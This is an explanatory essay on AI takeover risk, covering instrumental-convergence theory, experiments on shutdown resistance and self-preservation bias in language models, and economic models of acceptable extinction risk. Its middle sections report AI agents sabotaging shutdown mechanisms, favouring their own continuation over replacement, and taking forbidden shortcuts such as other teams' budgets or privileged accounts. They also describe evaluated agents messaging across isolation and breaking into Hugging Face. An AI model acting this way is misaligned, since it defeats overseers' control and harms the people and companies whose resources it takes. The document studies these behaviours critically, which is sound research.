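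John Clark Levin reached a similarly grim figure by different reasoning. He expects a superintelligence to kill either hardly anyone or almost everyone, because people would fight back if they saw the oceans about to boil. They would either stop the AI in time or force it to exterminate them. He compares this with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. He also doubts that a rogue AI would calmly weigh what it would give up by sparing people, since current systems that defy their users often behave irrationally.

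Levin estimates that about 89% of people would die if AIs took over. He gives a 29% chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant of people kept as if in a zoo, an 8% chance that between 1% and 99% of people die, and a 63% chance that fewer than 1% die. If about half of people die in the middle case, expected deaths are 29% + 4% = 33% of the population. Dividing that by the 37% chance of the two deadlier outcomes gives 89%.

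That calculation appears to leave out every takeover in which almost nobody dies. If such takeovers made up 29 of the 63 percentage points, the expected share killed would be 33 ÷ 66, or 50%, the same as Greenblatt's. Levin's argument against half-finished exterminations is fairly persuasive, but it does not show that takeovers with almost no deaths are rare.

### Losing Earth and losing the universe

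If some people would survive a takeover, extinction is less likely than takeover. In 2023, Christiano guessed that there was a 22% chance of an AI takeover and an 11% chance that most humans would die because of one. Bostrom says that if some people would survive, those who care only about people alive today can accept a higher probability of misalignment.

Bostrom's model allows a higher risk of takeover if some people would survive it, and how much higher depends on how the survivors live. With a 3% discount rate and a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, the model allows a 44% risk if a takeover would kill everyone. If it would kill half of all people and the survivors would live out ordinary lifespans, the model allows a 61% risk. If the survivors would get 1,400 healthy years, as people would after a successful launch, it allows 88%.

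The survivors could also be worse off than the dead. A participant in Christiano's exchange with Soares worried that readers would hear "50% chance of death" and imagine the other 50% as a small utopia. He asked why an AI that might have a trace of human kindness might not also have a trace of human cruelty, or of the wish to dominate others. Christiano answered that training gives an AI much less reason to develop spite than evolution gave humans. That makes cruelty less likely than kindness, but nobody can measure such small traces of either.

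On the impersonal view, the survival of some humans changes little. Even if the machines left people the whole solar system, humanity would still lose all but one of the 2 × 10²¹ stars it might have reached. Unless the machines did something worthwhile with the rest, a takeover in which nobody died would be nearly as great a loss as extinction. By Christiano's figures, somebody who mainly wants humanity to have a great future should therefore worry about the whole 22%, rather than just the 11% that matters to somebody who mainly wants people alive today to survive a takeover.

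## Whether AI systems seek resources they were not given

Omohundro and Bostrom argued, with examples such as a chess-playing robot, that AI systems with almost any goal will try to get more resources than people have given them. Researchers have since tried to prove a version of this claim, and philosophers have disputed what the proofs imply. Experimenters have also begun to measure what real AI systems do when a rule keeps them from finishing a task.

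### Why most goals favour staying switched on

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves that in many environments, most goals make it best to keep a range of options open. This follows from the structure of the environment and does not require the machine to have human-like instincts. The proof is a reply to some critics, who think the claim that AI systems seek resources they were not given comes from imagining machines as people.

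A simplified version of their example shows how the proof works. A robot can switch itself off for good, or it can enter a room with two spots, A and B, and stay at whichever it prefers. It cares only about where it ends up. There are six ways to assign scores of 3, 2 and 1 to "off", A and B, and each represents a possible goal. "Off" gets the top score in two of them and A or B in the other four, so staying on is best under two-thirds of the possible goals. If the room had nine spots, staying on would be best under nine-tenths.

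The general proof takes any goal under which switching off is best and swaps the scores of "off" and A, which makes staying on best. Each goal that favours switching off therefore has its own partner that favours staying on, so goals that favour switching off cannot outnumber those that favour staying on. The swap works when the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one, which is the "symmetry" the theorem requires.

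Turner and colleagues also gave power a definition. An agent has more power in a state *s* if it could do well from there under many different goals:

Power(*s*, *γ*) = (1 − *γ*)/*γ* × average of [*V*\*(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, and *V*\* is the most reward the agent could collect from *s* onwards. The discount factor *γ* lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much weight the agent gives to later rewards. The average is over the possible goals. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward the agent gets for being where it is, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as *γ* approaches 1. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a robot that is off has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number, and a robot standing in the room has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two.

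The theorem is strongest for agents that care only about their average reward over an unlimited future. These agents tend to avoid getting stuck in any one state, and designers often represent being switched off as such a state. In the video game Pac-Man, death leads to a single "game over" screen, while survival keeps thousands of other long-run outcomes possible. Most ways of scoring the game therefore favour staying alive, even if they are unrelated to the real scoring.

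From this, Turner and colleagues conjectured that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They did not prove this, and wrote that they did not yet understand formally when an agent that seeks power takes it away from others. They also assumed an agent that pursues its goal perfectly in a finite world it can observe completely, and acknowledged that even superhuman systems rarely behave perfectly in complicated environments.

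Later theorems relax some of these assumptions. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), one extends the result to a wider class of decision rules. Another assumes that the agent has learned some goal consistent with its training, rather than that it behaves perfectly. That is closer to how developers make AI systems, but it still assumes that training produces a goal. Turner has since argued that trained systems do not generally try to maximise the reward used to train them, which makes it risky to apply his theorem to them directly.

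### Which biases random desires produce

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligence, which he calls Sia, might have randomly chosen desires, and he asks what anyone could predict about Sia's choices. Nobody could predict a single decision between two actions, because random desires are equally likely to favour either one.

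He finds three biases when Sia has more options or makes a series of decisions. She is somewhat more likely to choose actions with less uncertain results, to keep her present desires, and to choose actions that allow more choices later. The third bias can be strong. Suppose Sia can take one of ten prizes but sees them one at a time, and the game ends when she takes one. If her desires are random, the first prize has a one in ten chance of being her favourite, so nine times out of ten she will wait.

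This is close to what Turner and colleagues proved, but Gallow denies that it amounts to a bias towards survival or wealth. His counterexample is a version of Russian roulette. Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or pull the trigger and face a one in six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Pulling the trigger leads to more possible choices, so a Sia with random desires may well prefer it, even though the safe option gives her a better chance of survival.

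Gallow also distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him with many of his aims, but he is not trying to become a billionaire, because trying would take time and might fail. A machine whose goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would only delay the delivery by stopping to acquire resources.

The milk example works because the errand is short and the machine has no use for anything afterward. Resources matter mostly because of what their owner can do with them later, so Gallow's results about single decisions have little bearing on the original claim. His results about series of decisions are more relevant, and they do show a bias, though a weaker and less specific one than Bostrom described. He also points out that one action can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. Somebody asked for a number between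 one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either.

Gallow finds the preservation of desires the most plausible of the aims on Bostrom's list. Suppose Sia will later choose between *a* and *b*, but could first change her desires so that she is certain to choose *a*. If she keeps her desires, she gets whichever option she likes better, which is the best of two random possibilities. If she changes them, she gets *a* with altered desires, which is only one random possibility. She therefore keeps her desires two times out of three, just as the robot stays on two times out of three. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, which Helena Ward and Jen Semler co-wrote, disputes even this, arguing that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals at all.

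### From useful power to catastrophic power

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad points out that an argument for catastrophe has to show that AI systems will pursue power so far that humanity permanently loses control. Showing that power would be useful to them, or that they would pursue some of it, is not enough. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Omohundro's chess robot would rob the bank because it has only one goal and no other values to hold it back.

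The first of his three complaints about the theorem is that it supports the wrong step in the argument. Resisting shutdown matters if a machine already wants something catastrophic, because people could not stop it. But a machine that wants to save the whales also has a reason to stay on, and the theorem does not show that the catastrophic goal is more likely.

The second is his "Dreamland" problem. Suppose engineers replace the single "off" state with a large network of harmless internal states, in which the machine can count sheep in many different ways but can never leave. In the example with spots A and B, a Dreamland of 98 states would contain the best outcome under 98% of the possible goals. By the same counting, most machines should prefer to go there. If that is right, the danger has an easy fix. But if the conclusion is absurd, because a sensible machine would see that counting sheep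 is much like being off, then the number of states is a poor guide to what a machine will do.

This weakens the counting argument more than it weakens Omohundro's. A robot that wants to win chess games cannot win any in Dreamland, no matter how many rooms Dreamland has. But Omohundro's reasoning works because it assumes the robot's goal concerns games in the outside world, and the theorem was supposed to hold without such an assumption about what machines will want.

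Thorstad's last objection is that we learn little about a machine's actual goals by shuffling them. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob, blackmail or murder her. Shuffling his values among those four outcomes would make him a criminal in three-quarters of cases. But his upbringing did not pick his values at random, so this does not mean he narrowly escaped becoming one. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They noted that designers usually try to specify a good goal and that some shuffles may be more likely than others, but they thought it might still be hard to find goals that give no bad incentives.

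This is reassuring only to the extent that training works, and Thorstad's evidence that it does is thin. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused, giving good moral reasons. The answer shows that the model could recognise the right thing to say, but not that it would act accordingly.

### When the prediction would be strongest

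In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney thinks there is some truth in the idea of convergence and tries to state it precisely. Tarsney counts one position as more powerful than another if it lets an agent bring about a wider range of results. Under several precise versions of this definition, agents with random goals are at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the less powerful one.

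The difficulty is that many positions can't be ranked. Adapting one of his proofs, suppose an agent faces a lottery over ten outcomes. It can either rule out one outcome, which leaves the other nine equally likely, or make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. The table gives its chance of a result it likes:

| What the agent wants | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
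| To avoid one terrible outcome | 100% | 92% |
| To get one wonderful outcome | 11% | 25% |

Neither choice gives more power in general. An agent's preference between them depends on whether it is easy or hard to please, so nobody can predict that preference without knowing something about the agent's goals.

The problem mostly disappears if an agent has a good chance of getting absolute or near-absolute power. Whatever the agent wants, being able to bring about any outcome is at least as good as any other position. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to predict behaviour best for a superhuman system that could realistically take control of nearly everything. He expects it to predict much less about AI systems in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people face rivals and seeking power has serious drawbacks. Most of the agents he models would be tempted by near-absolute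 power unless the drawbacks of seeking it were very large or their prospects were already very good without it.

This fits with Bostrom's argument, which limits the claim about unlimited expansion to a machine without significant rivals. It also makes the theory hard to test, because nobody can safely offer an AI system control of the world to see whether it accepts.

Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and he leaves open how often one agent's power comes at another's expense. It need not always do so. For example, if everyone in a group would accept any pizza topping that anyone else suggested, each person has complete power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and will not give way. He adds that a 50% chance of the first superintelligence seeking power "would be more than enough to worry about", so the theory need not be precise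 to matter.

### Amodei's doubt

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei described instrumental convergence as the intellectual basis of predictions that AI will inevitably destroy humanity. He wrote that more than a decade of working with messy systems had made him "somewhat skeptical of this overly theoretical mode of thinking". He thought people who do not build AI systems every day greatly underestimate how often "clean-sounding stories" turn out to be wrong.

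Häggström replied that nobody had ever denied the complications. He argued that if Amodei has learned something in the laboratory that makes the grim predictions likely to fail in humanity's favour, he should give everyone his concrete reasoning. Häggström said Amodei had instead offered a mixture of "it's complicated" and an appeal to authority. He also objected to the word "inevitably", since the theory's defenders need only claim that disaster is likely.

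Häggström is right that unpredictability is no reason for confidence, because if nobody can work out from first principles how an AI system will behave, nobody can work out that it will be harmless either. Amodei also runs a company that profits from building such systems. But someone can call a prediction poorly supported without having to prove the opposite. Gallow and Thorstad have published detailed reasons to think this prediction is poorly supported, so at least some of the reasoning Häggström wanted exists, though it does not come from Amodei. Gallow, like Amodei, ends by calling for less speculation and more careful empirical work.

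### Early tests and the trouble with prompts

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) tested whether language models adopt intermediate goals that nobody gave them. The researchers suspected that reinforcement learning would encourage this, because it rewards a model for reaching a result without specifying how. They therefore compared models trained this way, such as OpenAI's o1, with models trained mainly on human feedback about their answers. In one case, a model told to make money tried to copy itself.

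Omohundro predicted this sort of behaviour, but the test scenarios may have encouraged it. A model trained on thousands of stories about rogue AI may recognise the plot and continue it. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) rate the realism of this test, InstrumentalEval, as medium and think it mixes what a model can do with what it tends to do.

The same objection applies to some well-known tests of resistance to shutdown. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, gave models a series of simple tasks and a mechanism that would switch them off before they finished. Some models sabotaged the mechanism. According to *Existential Indifference* (2026), rates of resistance reached 97%, even when models were explicitly told not to interfere. But Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite a follow-up analysis that attributes much of this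 resistance to ambiguous instructions and sensitivity to wording. A model told both to finish its work and to allow a shutdown may disobey the second instruction because it gives priority to the first, not because it is trying to survive.

Even if an AI system clearly preferred to stay on, that would not show why. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes an experiment in which a small model chooses between KEEP and STOP in invented shutdown scenarios. The paper says that choosing KEEP resembles self-preservation but does not demonstrate any motive to survive. It also cites earlier questionnaires by Perez and colleagues, in which larger models expressed a stronger wish to keep their goals, and more training on human feedback increased the stated wish to avoid shutdown.

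### Asking a model to judge its own replacement

Questionnaires are a weak test of whether a model wants to survive, because developers can train it to deny this. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) looked for inconsistent answers instead. They gave a model the test scores of two AI systems, an old one in service and a slightly better candidate, and asked whether to replace the old one. They asked once with the model playing the old system and again with it playing the candidate.

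A consistent judge gives the same advice whether it plays the old system or the candidate to replace it. A model shows self-preservation bias, as the test defines it, if it argues for keeping the old system when it plays that system and for replacing it when it plays the candidate. Of 23 models tested on 1,000 scenarios, 13 did this more than 40% of the time. A model that answered by coin toss would do it 25% of the time, but it would also argue against itself in both roles 25% of the time, which the tested models hardly ever did.

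| Model | Share of scenarios with self-preservation bias |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 77.7% |
| Mistral Nemo | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.4% |
| GPT-5.1 Chat | 20.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% |

Biased models often invented reasons to suit their role. When they played the old system, they warned about costs and risks of switching that their instructions had not mentioned. When they played the candidate, they dismissed the same costs and called a tiny improvement a decisive advantage. The bias was strongest when the candidate was less than two percentage points better, and it persisted even when keeping the old system created a security risk.

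The main weakness of the test is that the instructions tell the model whose side it is on. The model may be arguing for its assigned side, as a lawyer does for a client, rather than trying to survive. None of the models was really about to be replaced. Describing the two systems as competitors increased the bias, and describing the successor as a continuation of the same system reduced it, but either explanation could account for both effects.

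Models showed less self-preservation bias when they reasoned more. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b showed the bias in 69.8% of scenarios when it reasoned briefly and 37.9% when it reasoned at length. A version of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B trained to reason scored 33.2%, against 76.6% for the ordinary version. If self-preservation were a calculated means to an end, as the theory of instrumental convergence holds, more calculation should not normally weaken it. The bias looks more like a careless habit of arguing for one's own side, which a model corrects when it reasons further. A sufficiently cunning model might also use the extra reasoning to hide the bias, but the test gives no particular sign of that.

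Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a low score but did well on a test of difficult science questions, so the bias is not an inevitable result of ability. The score rose from 20.3% to 61.3% between two successive OpenAI chat models, so the bias doesn't fade by itself as models improve either.

### What agents do when the honest way is blocked

The *Instrumental Choices* experiment deals more directly with resources. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues built seven computer tasks that resemble ordinary office work, each with an authorised way to finish and a tempting shortcut. These are four of them:

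| Task | Authorised way | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a cloud service running when its budget falls short | Scale the service or ask for an extension | Take credits from another team without approval |
| Submit a computing job before a deadline | Use the assigned account and ask for priority | Use an account with greater privileges |
| Finish an analysis before its computer shuts down | Ask for more time | Interfere with the shutdown |
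| Pass support work on to the next shift | Use the official queue | Leave hidden notes for future sessions |

They ran every task in eight versions. In the baseline version, a rule forbade the shortcut and the authorised way was open. Other versions added monitoring, made the rule vague, raised the stakes, permitted the shortcut, or blocked the authorised way so that only the shortcut would complete the task. They put most of the pressure in the files, deadlines and budgets that the agent would find as it worked, rather than in the instructions, to avoid inviting bad behaviour. Software checked what the agent had done, so the result did not depend on the agent's account of its reasons.

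Ten models made 1,680 attempts and took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of those cases, taking the shortcut in roughly 17% of their attempts. The other eight models took it in about 2% of theirs. Three of the seven tasks produced 85% of the cases. The shortcut was allowed in two of the eight versions, so some cases may not have broken a rule.

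Blocking the authorised way had the largest effect, raising the rate by 15.7 percentage points over the baseline. Telling the agents that success was critical had no comparable effect. When the authorised way was blocked, agents could obey only by leaving the job unfinished, and some broke the rule instead. So a model may take another team's budget because it cannot finish its task without it, even in an experiment designed not to hint that it should. That is instrumental resource seeking on a small scale, though the three researchers caution that their label describes an action and does not establish its cause.

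The 5.1% rate depends on the tasks and on how often the experimenters blocked the honest way to complete them, so it doesn't estimate how often AI agents misbehave in real use. Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently, a problem that realistic tasks reduce but don't remove. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite a study by Hopman and colleagues that looked for self-preservation and resource acquisition in realistic settings. It found low rates, but they changed a great deal when short passages in the prompt encouraged the model to act more independently, which companies that sell AI agents often want their agents to do.

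Agents may also collect things they have no use for. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes agents navigating a simple grid. When a locked door stood in the way, they reliably fetched the key. When there was a key but no door, they did slightly worse, even though the task was easier, because the useless key influenced what they did. The paper suggests that the models had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

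Thorstad discussed an older, much simpler system that learned to collect keys but ignore the chests they opened. He thought a modern language model was unlikely to make this mistake, because it could easily explain why the behavior was mistaken. But in the grid experiment, language models made a mild form of it. This is poor evidence for instrumental convergence, since the key served no goal. It does suggest that a system could gather resources out of habit, without working out that they would be useful, and arguments about what a rational agent would do don't rule that out.

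### Two incidents

In real cases, nobody has arranged the conditions to separate one explanation from another. An agent trained by a team at the Chinese company Alibaba reportedly diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency. This seems closer to what the theory predicts than any of the laboratory results, because money is useful for almost any goal. The case would strongly support the theory if the agent mined the coins because it expected them to help with its task. But it may have merely stumbled on a familiar use for a powerful computer, which would make the case more like that of the useless key.

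The second case was much larger. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them, and less to steal the answers.

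Like Omohundro's chess robot, which broke into computers to win more games, these agents broke into a company in connection with a score. If METR is right about the motive, a narrow aim was enough to lead hundreds of agents into systems they had no permission to use. The incident also weakens the objection that such behaviour appears only when an experimenter's prompt invites it, since the agents broke into a real company. However, they were taking part in an evaluation of their hacking ability, which encouraged attacks in a way that ordinary office work does not.

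### From a finished task to an endless one

The experiments and incidents support one part of the argument about the Sun fairly well. Some AI systems will take resources or access they were not given when this helps with an immediate task, even without hostility or any interest in power for its own sake. The better-controlled experiments suggest that this is uncommon, but the Hugging Face incident shows that it can do serious harm.

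The argument that a superintelligence would consume the solar system assumes a machine that always has a use for more energy and matter, and there is almost no evidence on whether AI systems behave this way. An agent that moves another team's credits to keep a service running has no evident reason to empty every other account in the company once the service is safe. The tasks in *Instrumental Choices* are short and have a definite end, so an agent that would keep acquiring resources indefinitely and one that would take only what it needed to finish could behave identically. The version in which the shortcut is permitted but useless comes closest to distinguishing them, because taking the shortcut does not help the agent with its task.

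A low rate in these tests also doesn't rule out that a superintelligence would seek resources it was not given. Tarsney argues that power-seeking is most predictable when near-absolute power is within reach, and no agent in these experiments had any prospect of that. A model deciding whether to take a few computing credits from a colleague's budget, at some risk of getting caught, faces a different choice from a machine that could take the Sun's entire output without opposition.

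## How much risk of extinction the benefits could justify

When governments decide whether to make a road safer, they often compare the cost with what people will pay for a slightly lower chance of dying. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applied this method to a technology that might make everyone rich or kill everyone. *American Economic Review: Insights* published the paper in 2024.

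### Growth bought with a yearly risk

In Jones's simple model, an advanced AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate *g* a year, but each year there is a probability *δ* that it ends humanity. A planner chooses how many years, *T*, to run it. If humanity survives, people keep the higher consumption for good. The planner maximises:

*e*^(−*δT*) × *u*(*c*₀*e*^(*gT*))

Here *u*(*c*) is the wellbeing a person gets from a year with consumption *c*, and being dead counts as zero. The best moment to stop comes when:

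*v*(*c*) = *g*/*δ*

where *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For Americans it is about 6. Economists typically value the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at $10 million, or $250,000 a year, and average consumption is about $40,000. The ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra money does less for them.

Jones set *g* at 10%, five times the usual American rate, and made up two values of *δ* for illustration. If *δ* is 1%, the planner runs the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How long that takes depends on *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value:

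| Diminishing returns | Years of running the AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic (*γ* = 1) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| Stronger (*γ* = 2) | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| Stronger still (*γ* = 3) | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If *δ* is 2%, the planner never switches the AI on in any of the three cases, because *g*/*δ* is then 5, which is less than the 6 that a year of life is already worth.

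A simpler gamble shows why *γ* matters so much. Set today's consumption at 1. To match the American figure, logarithmic utility has to be 6 + ln *c*, and utility with *γ* = 2 has to be 7 − 1/*c*. Both equal 6 today. Suppose an AI will either multiply everyone's consumption at once or kill everyone. The gamble is worthwhile if the chance of survival times the new utility is more than 6:

| Consumption multiplied by | Utility, logarithmic | Highest acceptable risk | Utility, *γ* = 2 | Highest acceptable risk |
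|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.69 | 10% | 6.50 | 8% |
| 10 | 8.30 | 28% | 6.90 | 13% |
| 55 | 10.01 | 40% | 6.98 | 14% |
| 1 million | 19.82 | 70% | 7.00 | 14% |

Logarithmic utility (*γ* = 1) grows by 2.3 with every tenfold increase in wealth, so a large enough fortune justifies almost any risk. With *γ* = 2, utility never exceeds 7. Even a life of infinite wealth would be only a sixth better than an ordinary American life, so nobody should accept more than a one in seven chance of extinction to get it. Jones finds the logarithmic result unappealing, and economists often assume a *γ* above 1.

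Even one in seven is too high a limit, because people would get richer without AI. When Jones allows for ordinary growth of 2% a year, the highest risk of extinction that infinite wealth could justify falls by half, to 7%.

### Why longer lives change the answer

Jones's second model adds medicine. The risk now comes all at once, when people adopt the AI. Without it, 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100. With it, the death rate may halve, which doubles life expectancy to 200. The table gives the highest risk worth taking:

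| | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly logarithmic (*γ* = 1.01) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| *γ* = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| *γ* = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

The cautious planners in the lower two rows would accept far more risk for a doubled lifespan than for infinite wealth, because an extra year of life adds a whole year's wellbeing, while more consumption only makes each year a little better. Jones describes longer lives and extinction risk as "in the same units".

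His planner discounts the future by 1% a year, on top of the 1% of people who die each year. A steady stream of wellbeing is therefore worth 50 times its yearly amount (1/0.02). If the death rate halves, it is worth about 67 times that amount (1/0.015). The planner should then accept an extinction risk of up to about 25% (1 − 50/67), even if nobody gets any richer.

Jones and the economist Robert Hall used similar reasoning in 2007 to explain why countries spend a growing share of their income on health as they get richer. A person who already owns a good car gains more from another year of life than from a second car. Bostrom's limit of 97% also comes from longer lives, but in that calculation he assumes 1,400 years instead of 200 and applies no discounting.

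### When to stop waiting

Jones mostly asks whether to use an AI with a given level of risk, though he notes that it may be best to delay while people can still make it safer. In 2021, Damon Binder proposed a rule for how long to delay.

Suppose other dangers, such as nuclear war, would end humanity at a rate of *λ* a year, and a launch at time *t* would succeed with probability *P*(*t*). Success removes the other dangers for good, and failure kills everyone. People should keep waiting as long as:

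*P*′(*t*)/*P*(*t*) > *λ*

The left side is the proportional rate at which the chance of success is improving. If a year of research would raise that chance from 90% to 91%, the proportional gain is 1.1%. If other dangers pose a risk of 0.1% a year, that gain easily justifies waiting. The best time to launch is when the yearly gain has fallen to 0.1%.

If the risk of failure falls at a steady rate *k*, the rule is to launch when that risk reaches *λ*/(*λ* + *k*), which is 1% if *k* is 10% a year and *λ* is 0.1%. Bostrom's timing formula has almost the same form but gives 19% for the same rate of progress. The difference is almost entirely because Binder counts only human extinction as the danger of waiting, while Bostrom counts each person's own death, at 2.5% a year.

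Binder's rule also implies that if *λ* never falls, people should launch at some point however dangerous the machine is, because humanity will eventually die out anyway. A government that fears for its own survival will use a larger *λ* than humanity should. If it thinks it has a 1% chance of destruction each year, it will launch at a risk of 9%. Binder worried that publishing a safety technique might backfire by lowering the risk to a level that such a government would accept but that is still too high for everyone else. That would happen only if the government would otherwise have waited for an even lower risk.

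### Hurrying through a dangerous period

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) extends the point about other dangers to technology as a whole. Suppose the yearly risk depends only on how advanced technology is, and humanity is passing through a stage where that risk is 0.1%. If the stage lasts a century, the total risk is 9.5%. If technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts fifty years and the total risk is 4.9%. If technology stops advancing during that stage, the yearly risk never ends, and humanity has even odds of lasting about 700 years.

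Speed helps only if a safer stage follows. Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner think one may follow, because richer societies will pay more for safety. As consumption grows, giving up a little of it hurts less and there is more to protect. Danger could therefore rise at first and later fall, as pollution has in some countries. In their basic model, humanity can survive indefinitely only if *γ* is above 1. The same strong diminishing returns that make Jones's planner cautious about AI would therefore eventually make a rich society safe.

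They illustrate this with a *γ* of 1.5, which they consider a central estimate. (In the one-off gamble above, that value would limit the acceptable extinction risk to 25%, even for infinite wealth.) In their example, danger is about 0.1% a year today and peaks in roughly 25 years, and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving in the long run. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by only 0.7 percentage points, and a one-off extinction risk of 1.1% from the jump would cancel the gain.

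A one-off risk of that kind is the main exception to their argument. A nuclear arsenal is dangerous for as long as it exists, but a new technology may be dangerous mainly when people first try it, and launching a superintelligence looks much more like the second case. If each experiment with a new technology carries a fixed risk, doing the experiments faster leaves the total risk unchanged, and only stopping reduces it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say this is true of Jones's AI model. If experiments are more dangerous when many happen at once, doing them faster raises the total risk, although some precautions, such as testing wastewater for new diseases, can cover many experiments with no more effort than one.

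The argument can also fail if only some technologies speed up. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, protective measures improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology accelerates, and the chance of long-run survival, which would otherwise be positive, falls to zero. AI development might follow this pattern if companies can double how fast systems become more capable but not how fast researchers learn to align them. The argument also depends on governments responding sensibly to danger, at least eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that severe and lasting policy failures could reverse their result, and they do not oppose regulating risky technologies.

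### What a lower risk would be worth

A planner who would accept a 29% risk should still pay a lot to reduce it. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) notes that the United States gave up about 4% of economic output during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person. Spread over twenty years, that amount could justify spending 5% of national output annually on reducing the risk, if the spending were effective enough.

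In most of the cases he modelled, Jones found that spending at least 1% of output a year to reduce the risk was justified, even without counting future generations. For the United States, that is roughly $300 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion about catastrophes in general in a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending, whereas basing policy on the distant future would require extreme sacrifices that no democratic government could impose.

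The economist Danial Lashkari praised the boldness of Jones's spending paper in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, but stressed the "huge uncertainty" about its parameters. One of these is how much safety a dollar buys, which hardly anybody has measured. The $10 million figure is also doubtful for large risks, because economists infer it from choices about small ones, such as how much extra pay workers want for dangerous jobs. It would imply that each person should pay $1 million to remove a 10% risk, which most people do not have. The case for spending 1% of output doesn't depend on applying the figure to risks that large.

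### The probabilities people state

In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues for the latest edition of its survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean was 18%, and about a quarter gave 25% or more.

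Only about 10% of those invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because they now publish less. However, AI Impacts' *FAQ* notes that four versions of the question got similar answers in 2023, so the result does not depend on one particular wording.

Several people estimated the risk after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI companies were gambling with humanity's future. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports an estimate from Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* gives estimates from Geoffrey Hinton and a panel of more than 270 experts. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* includes Neel Nanda's estimate, and *Will AI kill us all---or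 just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes estimates from Geoffrey Irving and Marcus Williams.

| Who | What might happen | When | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Human extinction | Within ten years | More than 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | AI kills all humans | Potentially within ten years | 10% |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | Human extinction | No date | At least 10% |
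| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Human extinction | No date | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Human extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70%, reportedly |
| Panel of 270 experts | More than a million deaths, or losses above $100 billion | Within five years, without more safeguards | 10% |

Amodei said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes other than extinction. In *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Soares told Scripps News that everyone's death was "the most likely outcome". His book with Yudkowsky implies a probability close to 100% if anyone builds superintelligence with current techniques.

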